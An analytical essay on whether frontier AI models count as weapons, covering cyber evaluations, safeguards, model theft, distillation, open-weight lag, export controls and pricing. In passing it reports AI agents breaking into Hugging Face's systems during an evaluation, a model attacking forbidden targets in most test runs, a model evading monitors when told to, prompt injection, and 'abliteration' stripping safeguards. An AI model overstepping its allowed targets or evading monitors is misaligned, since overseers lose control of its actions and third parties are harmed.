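A second company soon had a model that could take over The Last Ones. In its May results, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done it in three of ten attempts, the same score as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models. But both models are closed, so an attacker whom both companies turn away has to use something else.

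Many attackers already use models other than Mythos or Astra. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI found that its users mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The Vanguard USA quotes the bureau as saying that these models are capable enough, fairly cheap and have few visible guardrails. Withholding Mythos or Astra would not have stopped most of these attackers, so the second premise looks false for ordinary crime against poorly defended targets. Anthropic made a similar point in June about a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company's account, as given in the blog TechnoLlama, the bypass turned up only minor flaws that other public models could find.

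But on Zero Energy, where the target was better defended, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models succeeded every time, so someone with a slightly older model could not do what someone with the newest one could. Such a gap seems real, but it is hard to predict how long it will last.

The plausibility of the second premise also depends on who holds the model. A large intelligence service already employs people who can break into well-defended networks, so a model mainly lets it attack more targets at lower cost. A small criminal group may have nobody with that skill. The premise is therefore most plausible for unskilled attackers with difficult targets, and least plausible for the powerful states that people often have in mind when they compare AI to arms.

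### One skill for defenders and attackers

Safeguards are hard to make effective because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding one to attack. New Zealand's NCSC makes this point about software developers and criminals in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, and TechnoLlama adds that the defensive ability cannot be enabled separately.

But the seller of a model can more easily tell attackers from defenders in the later stages of an attack. A programmer repairing her own software needs to know where the flaw is and how to fix it. She may want a working attack to prove that the flaw is real, but she doesn't need to take over a stranger's network. A filter aimed at the later stages can therefore prevent a good deal of harm without blocking most repair work. It most hinders the professional testers whom companies hire to break into their systems, because these testers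 do everything an attacker does.

OpenAI's figures suggest that such safeguards stop most attempts to get around them, but not all. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also backs up the refusals with filters and monitoring.

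OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and even work with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a flagged task stops for API customers, whereas ChatGPT users may get the chance to review it.

The company also refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and it planned to give defenders Astra's advanced cyber abilities through a trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. Judging who is asking is easier than judging what a request is for, but dishonest customers could still gain access. Safeguards can separate much harmful use from ordinary use, though they will let some attackers through and block some defenders. The third premise is too strong if it means that safeguards cannot separate the two at all.

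### Two senses of "exploitable"

People who call a model exploitable may mean that anyone with access can use it for harm, as they could a rifle. They may also mean that an outsider can turn it against its owner or user, as a burglar could with a guard dog that obeys anyone who knows the right command.

The best-known danger of the second kind is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480, a large improvement but perhaps not enough for an agent that reads thousands of hostile pages. However, Astra was also more useful than its predecessor to an attacker who had full access to it.

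A state that worries about people with access using a model to do harm might restrict who can buy it. But restricting buyers does little to protect the remaining ones from outsiders who hijack the model. For that, they need a better-built model, which a bank that uses Astra to handle its correspondence also has good reason to want.

The two problems can occur together. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found attackers stealing AI customers' access keys and using the models those keys unlocked, at the customers' expense, to search for more keys.

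AI can also cause harm when no one involved is malicious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later built a test inspired by the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The company has since cautioned that a model that never fails such tests may still be unreliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. The weapons argument is about who should hold a model, but choosing the right holder is not enough if that holder cannot control it.

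### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic sells the same weights as Fable, with safeguards, and as Mythos, with some of them lifted. Is either product a weapon?

If only the weights matter, Mythos and Fable must be classified the same way, so calling Mythos a weapon means also calling a student's Fable account a weapon, even if she uses it to improve her essays. It seems more sensible to classify each product by what it lets customers do, because they never receive the weights. Mythos lets them find flaws and write attacks, which Fable prevents as long as its filters work.

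Gupta and Reddie would count a system as a weapon if its harmful effect is immediate or needs only "low-resource modifications", but not if it needs substantial retraining. How much work it takes to turn Fable into Mythos depends on who is doing it. Anthropic only has to change the filters, and a thief with the weights has no filters to defeat, but a Fable customer would have to get past them. The same weights can therefore be a ready means of attack for Anthropic or a thief but not for the customer.

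"Dual-use item" still describes Mythos better than "munition", though it may need strict control. A rifle is a weapon even before it is sold, because it is made for shooting. Mythos seems more like a locksmith's tools, which are useful both to owners who have lost their keys and to burglars. Anthropic sells it to vetted customers, many of whom want to repair software. Fable is an ordinary product as long as its safeguards work. A state worried about attacks would therefore have more reason to control who holds the weights and who may turn off the filters than who buys Fable.

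## What a developer owns and how exclusivity is lost

Whether states can deny a model to their adversaries depends on how much its developer can keep to itself. The law helps developers do this, but less than one might expect.

### Which right covers which part

No single intellectual property right covers an AI system. Under American law, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, copyright can cover the code, patents can cover eligible systems and methods, trade-secret law can cover the weights, training data and prompts, and trade marks cover the brand. Copyright is a poor fit for the weights, which are the part a rival would most want.

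Copyright protects what an author expresses. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, points out that an automated process generates a model's weights, so no individual writes them. Sousa e Silva also notes that weights are numbers and not text in a programming language. This second point seems weak, since ordinary software keeps its copyright after a machine translates it into numbers. The lack of an author is a more serious objection to copyright in weights. In August 2023, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an American court refused copyright for a picture made without human involvement. A developer could reply that its engineers chose the data and decided which answers to reward, but shaping the conditions in which something develops doesn't make someone its author.

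The European Union has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment and needs no author, but it probably does not cover weights. It applies to collections of independent items that people can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

A patent can protect a training method for about twenty years, even against a rival who discovers it independently. In return, the inventor has to publish how the method works, so a patent is a poor choice for a company whose rivals could not have worked it out themselves. Registering a copyright also requires disclosure, though less of it. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* warns that at least part of the copy an applicant deposits with the US Copyright Office becomes public, and that copyright does not cover a model's architecture or training method.

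The remaining option is trade secret protection, which covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily get it by proper means, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) observes that the information need not have been created by a human, so closed weights qualify easily. But the right protects only against people who take the secret improperly. A rival who trains an equally good model from scratch hasn't violated it, and a developer that publishes its weights no longer has a secret.

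Contracts fill some of the gaps. A developer can make customers promise not to copy the model, resell access or train competing systems on its answers. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence, because copyright and trade-secret law are both hard to apply to weights. This seems too pessimistic about trade-secret law, at least for weights that never leave the developer's machines. The argument is more persuasive for the model's answers, which customers receive lawfully. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind someone who steals the model.

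### *United States v. Ding*

In the best-known recent prosecution over AI secrets, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts the prosecution's case. Over roughly a year, Ding copied to his personal cloud account more than 500 confidential files about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China, which proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors also said that, while he was in China, an intern used his identification card to make it look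 as if he was at the office.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but he upheld the trade-secret convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

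So trade-secret law does cover AI technology, even when prosecutors cannot prove espionage. But Ding's files described the systems used to train models, so the court did not have to decide anything about model weights. The case also shows that the remedy is slow. Ding kept copying files for about a year, using methods the judge found feeble, and neither the prison sentence nor the restitution can take back what he may have told others.

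### Access, licences and companies

Developers mostly sell access to their models without handing over the weights. They can also sell a licence to hold a copy, which suits a bank or a ministry that will not send its data to anyone else's computers. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installing its systems on customers' premises, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). Each copy of a closed model that a customer holds is another copy that somebody could steal.

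A developer can also license a model for free. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work with very few conditions.

Under an exclusive licence, the developer promises not to give the same rights to anyone else. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but only the right to the underlying model was exclusive, and OpenAI went on selling access to it. More importantly, an exclusive licence doesn't bind the developer's rivals, so if a competitor is about to release something as good, the buyer is paying for only a few months' lead.

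Finally, investors can buy all or part of the company. Z.ai raised about $560 million by selling some 37 million shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Those shareholders own part of the company's future profits but have no right to a copy of the weights. Someone who buys the whole company gets the weights, the chip contracts and probably most of the staff, so they have a good chance of owning the next model too. Since models become outdated quickly, the next one may well be worth more than the current one.

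### Secrecy and computers

Copying a frontier model costs almost nothing, as with a film, but running the copy takes expensive chips rather than an ordinary laptop. The owner is therefore protected both because others don't have the file and because most of them could not run it for many users if they did.

Someone who copies a model's weights also needs chips to run it, and how many depends on what they want to do. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, fits on two chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal gang or an intelligence service could easily get those. A company that wants to sell answers to millions of people needs thousands of chips, which may be harder to get than the weights.

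A model's secret weights can also lose value without leaking. The weights don't change, but they are worth less once rivals build better models. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training and has no equal for six months. To recover that money during its lead, it must earn $50 million a month above its running costs. If the lead lasts only three months, that figure rises to $100 million.

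### Theft

To steal a closed model, a thief has to get into the developer's network (or already work there), obtain the credentials for the machines that hold the weights, and move a very large file out without anyone stopping the transfer. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for weights, according to the attacker that each should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs;
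- SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets;
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders;
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state services;
- SL5 should stop the same services when the theft is a top priority for them.

The researchers listed 38 ways to attack, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and thought that protecting against the strongest states would take much more investment over several years.

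Developers have since claimed to meet something like the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls meant to protect the weights from most non-state attackers. Its standard explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. One control takes advantage of the weights' large file size by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take eleven and a half days to leave, giving the security team that long to notice.

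These are the company's own claims, and outsiders can't easily check them. They are also about stopping criminals, whereas the weapons argument is mostly about foreign states. A government can forbid a developer to sell to a foreign country, but that country's intelligence service may still be able to steal the model if the developer's security isn't designed to stop a determined intelligence service.

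The models themselves may make theft easier. Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models defeated in AISI's tests, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the models had to gain administrative control of the research domain, which is roughly the access a thief of weights would want. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. However, the task ended once the model had recovered an administrator's password hash. It didn't have to copy a terabyte out of the network while people watched for that. The network was also small, and some standard Windows protections were off. The results are a reason to worry about SL2 security, but they are weak evidence about a laboratory that takes the threat seriously.

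### Distillation

To distil a model (the teacher), a rival sends it many questions and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the answers. Training works token by token. If the student gave the next token in the teacher's answer a probability of 10%, the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability slightly. After millions of such adjustments, the student answers more like the teacher, even on questions the rival never asked the teacher.

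In the original version of the technique, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it picks. Buyers of access usually see only the text, but they can make up for this by collecting many answers, and by getting answers that set out the reasoning step by step. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost only $50,000. The rival still needs a fairly good model of its own to start from, and the chips to train it.

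In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a seller might miss the pattern for some time. In the same month OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Traffic records alone also cannot show how much those companies gained, since they might have built nearly as good a model anyway.

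Distillation may transfer dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 did better than earlier open-weight models but far worse than the leading American ones, and the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This could be because a student model learns only from the answers it sees, and a teacher model with working safeguards supplies few attacks. If that is right, restricting Mythos to vetted customers also keeps most would-be distillers from its most dangerous answers. This is a guess, though, and Moonshot may instead have put little effort into training K3 to hack.

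Distillation breaks the seller's terms of use if those terms forbid it, and the seller can then close the account or sue for breach. But suing a company in Beijing over a contract signed under a false name would be difficult. Copyright is unlikely to help, because American law gives no copyright in purely machine-made text, so the developer may own nothing in the answers. Trade-secret law is also hard to use, because American law treats reverse engineering as a proper means of learning a secret, and the seller handed over the answers itself. The seller's best argument is probably that the distiller used fake accounts, since misrepresentation counts as an improper means. The seller would have a much harder time pursuing a distiller who bought access honestly in a country where the seller does business.

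### How far open models lag

A developer can also end exclusivity deliberately by publishing a model's weights. Usually a competitor of the leading developer does this, releasing an open-weight model about as good as the previous generation of closed ones. Anyone with chips can then run a model comparable to what the leader had been selling.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (Edwards and Emberson, listed under *Open-weight models*). The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

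Epoch's estimate of four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's estimate to seven or eight months. But people who run private tests often rent open models from third parties, and a badly configured copy would make the gap look larger than it is.

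For the weapons argument, cyber ability matters more than average ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also ran the models on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. In most of 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the cyber gap seems to have narrowed while the general gap measured by Epoch grew slightly.

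### Did an open Mythos Preview appear?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. AISI warned against this sort of inference. Its estimate covered models up to February, and it did not claim that open developers would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, so the prediction is a fairly good test of whether the lag still holds.

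On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic then tested the model on ExploitBench, where it produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is well within what chance would produce. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had always failed. Working with human researchers, it also found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that reads files from the computer of anyone who visits a malicious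 page.

Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's safeguards with "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it refuses less, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making a free rival look dangerous, but it also has an interest in being thought far ahead, and its own figures weaken that impression.

Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. In tests by Irregular, which had also tested Astra, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this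 was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

By November there were more candidates. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, reached about 81% of the objectives, and DeepSeek's open-weight model reached 73%. On the harder network, where the attacker had to pass through one company to reach another, Daybreak scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's model scored 21. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models. But that trial used web applications with planted flaws, a much easier target than Chrome,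 and none of the five closed models came from Anthropic.

So the prediction came true near the start of the period for one important skill, writing an attack on a browser flaw. The evidence is mixed for long attacks on whole networks, and I would not call GLM-5.3 the equal of Mythos Preview there.

States and developers can delay adversaries' access to a model's capabilities, but the case of Mythos Preview is evidence that they can't deny it permanently. Nobody needed to steal Mythos Preview, because within five months a company in Beijing released a partly comparable model that any state or gang could download. The delay starts again with each new capability. If the lag is the same for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" in early September, an open-weight equivalent should appear between January and April 2027.

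The value of a delay that long depends on the threat. In a contest between intelligence services, having the better model matters, so a state that stays five months ahead of its rival has a real advantage. A criminal attacking a hospital only needs a model good enough to get past that hospital's defences, so a delay helps only if the hospital uses the time to repair its systems. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

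### Export controls after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints". The weight file is no longer one of them, because copies will remain on foreign sites and private disks even if officials order an American website to take it down.

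The government could act most simply before publication, by requiring a licence to release the weights. American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public, so the government would have to treat publishing as a kind of export, as it once did with encryption. Developers would no doubt cite *Bernstein*, in which a judge held that source code is speech. Their case would be weaker than Bernstein's, since people don't write or read weights as they do source code. The larger difficulty is that Z.ai and DeepSeek don't need an American licence to publish in China.

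This reverses the situation when the American government first studied the question. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, dates from a time when many American open models were better than most closed models built abroad. NTIA worried that rival states could get around the chip controls by using American weights, since they would not need the hardware to train such models themselves. It also admitted that the additional risk was unknown, and noted that state-backed hackers had used OpenAI's closed models, which suggests that adversaries don't always prefer open ones. China now makes the best open models, so a ban on publishing American weights would do little to keep China from having them.

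Governments could still limit the use of a free model by restricting the chips it runs on. They can restrict chip exports and, if the law allows, the renting of computers to foreign customers. They can also restrict technical help, so an American engineer who adapts a downloaded model for a foreign missile programme may need a licence for that work, even though anyone may have the model.

These controls work best against large users and against the training of the next model, but even there they have limits. In August Z.ai tested GLM-5.3-Flash under a false name, and according to News Anyway it processed about 23 trillion tokens in six days, all on Chinese chips, using software that made up for the chips' smaller memory and bandwidth. The American restrictions had made the work harder but had not stopped it. The controls barely affect small users. In one of Anthropic's tests the same model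 combined two known flaws into a working attack with eight hours of computing and twenty minutes of a person's attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and it is hard to see how an export control could catch a purchase that small.

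## How the price of a model is set

A company that sells access to a model pays once to train it, then pays for computing power every time a customer uses it. The price of each use has to at least cover that computing power, and total sales also have to recover the cost of training.

### Training once, running many times

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $5 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date must charge $15 per million to break even. One that sells 1,000 trillion can charge $6, so a large developer can undercut a small one with an equally good model. But once the $1 billion has been spent, any price above $5 is better than losing the sale. Competition can therefore push the price down towards the running cost, where no developer recovers the cost of training.

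The best public figures come from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Subtracting partner fees and marketing as well left 66 cents. The company spent at least another $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year.

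The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) puts Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 at minus 94%, meaning the company spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned.

The 85% margin probably overstates how profitable a model is. Anthropic trains and serves its models on the same pool of computers and does not disclose how it divides the cost between the two. Training is also closer to a running expense than to a one-off investment, because models age quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. OnlyCFO calculates that the margin would be about 55% if half of research and development counted as a cost of sales, though the choice of half is arbitrary.

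### From $25 to $8 per million tokens

The Mythos line shows how quickly a price can change. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job that used 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, such as looking for flaws in a fairly large program, therefore cost $50 for input and $25 for output, or $75 in total. The table shows the cost of the same job on the later versions and on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos.

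| Model | Released in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | $5 | $25 | $15 |
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 | $75 |
| Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 | $24 |

The price of a Mythos model fell by 68% within seven months, but the newest one still costs 60% more for this job than Opus 4.6 did. This calculation is accurate only if every model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely the case.

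List prices don't reflect every change in what users pay. In September, Axios reported, Anthropic left the price of Fable at $10 and $50 but cut the charge for re-reading text the model had already processed by 75%. Programs that work for hours re-read the same text constantly, so the cut makes them considerably cheaper to run. On Fable 5.2, re-reading costs $0.20 per million tokens. If 1.5 million of the 2 million input tokens in the example were re-read text, the job would cost $12.30 instead of $24, excluding any charge for storing the text.

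Anthropic does not publish what each model costs to run, so outsiders can only judge from the circumstances whether the first price reflected cost, scarcity or market power.

Cost probably does not fully explain the price. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 at 40% of the price and described it as comparable or somewhat stronger. A more efficient design may explain part of the cut, but the computers are very unlikely to have become that much cheaper in two months.

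The scarcity of computing power clearly affected the price. According to Anthropic's prospectus, customers have consistently wanted more than the company's computers could supply, so running Mythos Preview took chip time away from other customers or from training. A high price discourages waste. But computing power was still scarce in June, when Anthropic released a model of this class to the general public at a lower price. If scarcity alone had set the price, more buyers should have pushed it up, unless the new model was much cheaper to run.

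The remaining explanation is market power. In April no other company sold a model that could do what Mythos Preview did, but by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April score on AISI's simulated network. The price fell soon after the monopoly ended, as one would expect, but the timing is weak evidence that competition caused the drop.

However, a company exploiting a monopoly does not usually start by giving the product away. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would pay the $25 and $125 rates only afterwards. At those rates, $100 million pays for about 1.3 million jobs like the one above. The credits also cost Anthropic less than $100 million. If serving Mythos Preview cost 15% of its price, the same share as for Anthropic's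 sales in general, providing them cost closer to $15 million, plus whatever the company could have earned by using the chips for something else.

So the first asking price was not much of a market price, and the early partners mostly did not pay it. Anthropic could ask for it because nobody else had such a model, and it had little reason to ask for less while its chips were fully in use.

### Rationing, and different prices for different buyers

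A seller that is short of computing power can also limit how much each customer uses. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic included it in its flat-rate subscriptions for an introductory period. Under a flat rate, an extra request costs the customer nothing, so heavy users have no reason to use less. On 7 July the company moved Fable to metered credits because it lacked capacity, according to Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026).

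Two weeks later Anthropic partly reversed the decision. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that the more expensive plans included Fable again from 20 July. Subscribers could spend only half of their usage limits on it, however, and those limits fell by a third the same day. Their Fable allowance was therefore about a third of what their plan had previously allowed for all models. People on the $20 plan got a single $100 credit, enough for three jobs of the size in the table. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these models, wondered whether Anthropic would have to train less to free chips for serving Fable.

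The Decoder attributed the reversal to competition, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly "at a third of the cost". That figure seems exaggerated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists Sol at $5 and $30, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Running one large set of tests cost $3,443 on Sol and $5,631 on Fable, a saving of about 39%. A difference of that size could still draw away many customers.

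Anthropic also charges different buyers different prices for the same weights. A fast mode of Fable or Mythos 5.2 costs twice as much, and on Fable it runs up to 2.5 times as fast. Processing Fable requests inside the United States costs 10% more. Very large customers may pay less than the list price, but sellers rarely publish such discounts. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* notes that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Customers that large are in a strong position to bargain.

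Vetted buyers of Mythos pay no more than buyers of Fable, although they get abilities that few others sell. An arms dealer would presumably charge extra for such abilities.

### How fast prices are falling

Almost everyone agrees that a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but estimates of the yearly drop in price range from 40% to a factor of 900, mainly because researchers are measuring different things.

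The largest reported price falls compare very different products. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. GPT-3 was the best model of its day, while Flash was a cheap model in Google's range. Flash was far more capable than GPT-3, so the fall at constant quality was even larger, but the best model of 2025 cost far more than $0.10. The same paper lists OpenAI's o1-pro at $150 per million input tokens.

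Researchers at Epoch AI fixed a level of performance on a test and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached it. They found that this price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT FutureTech, measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token. Reasoning models use more tokens, so an answer can cost more even when each token is cheaper. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold at the highest scores and 1.7-fold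 at the lowest.

The paper also tries to separate the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so sellers cannot charge much more than the computers cost, and the price should mostly follow technical progress. After looking only at open-weight models and removing the fall in hardware prices, the paper attributes a fall in price by a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster, which suggests that competition was also reducing their developers' margins.

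*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how fast prices fell across the whole market, not just for the cheapest model at each level of ability. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of ability built from 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, though the range of uncertainty is wide. Individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when several strong models appeared. The constant-quality price did not fall between January and July 2026.

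Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but this is weak evidence that prices were stable. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman, which estimated that the price had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu accepts that the new data cannot test that estimate.

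These findings can all be true. A buyer with a fixed job, such as sorting customer complaints, can switch to the cheapest model that does it and may cut its costs by 80 or 90% a year. A buyer who always wants the best model doesn't get that saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The second buyer matters more when considering AI as a weapon, because attacking well-defended targets requires the newest models.

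### Whether frontier models are becoming commodities

If frontier models were becoming commodities in the economists' sense, their sellers should end up charging similar prices and earning little above their costs.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats tokens as close enough to a commodity for traders to buy and sell them in advance, as they do electricity. It describes suppliers with spare capacity selling below their running costs to win customers. That may have been true of some companies, but in 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity and a large margin. Tokens from different models are also not interchangeable, because models use different numbers of them for the same work. When Taboga compared models on the same set of tests, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens, while the median model used 63 million.

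Prices have not converged either. In July 2026 the job in the table would have cost $30 on Fable 5, $16 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $9 on Kimi K3 and less than $4 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could have undercut everyone, as DeepSeek had done with its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60. Moonshot instead charged several times as much as its cheaper rivals for a model that was near the frontier, and demand exceeded its computing capacity so much that it had to stop taking new subscribers for a time.

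Buyers have become more willing to switch. Customers can easily change models on the OpenRouter marketplace, so it should be among the first places where models trade like commodities. In mid-2025 closed models still handled about 80% of its tokens, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The share held by the closed models of the four leading American developers, which was calculated differently from the 80% figure, fell from 64% to 23% in the eighteen months to July 2026. Their weekly use rose nearly fortyfold over that period, but the whole market grew even faster. Some of that growth may be work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices for.

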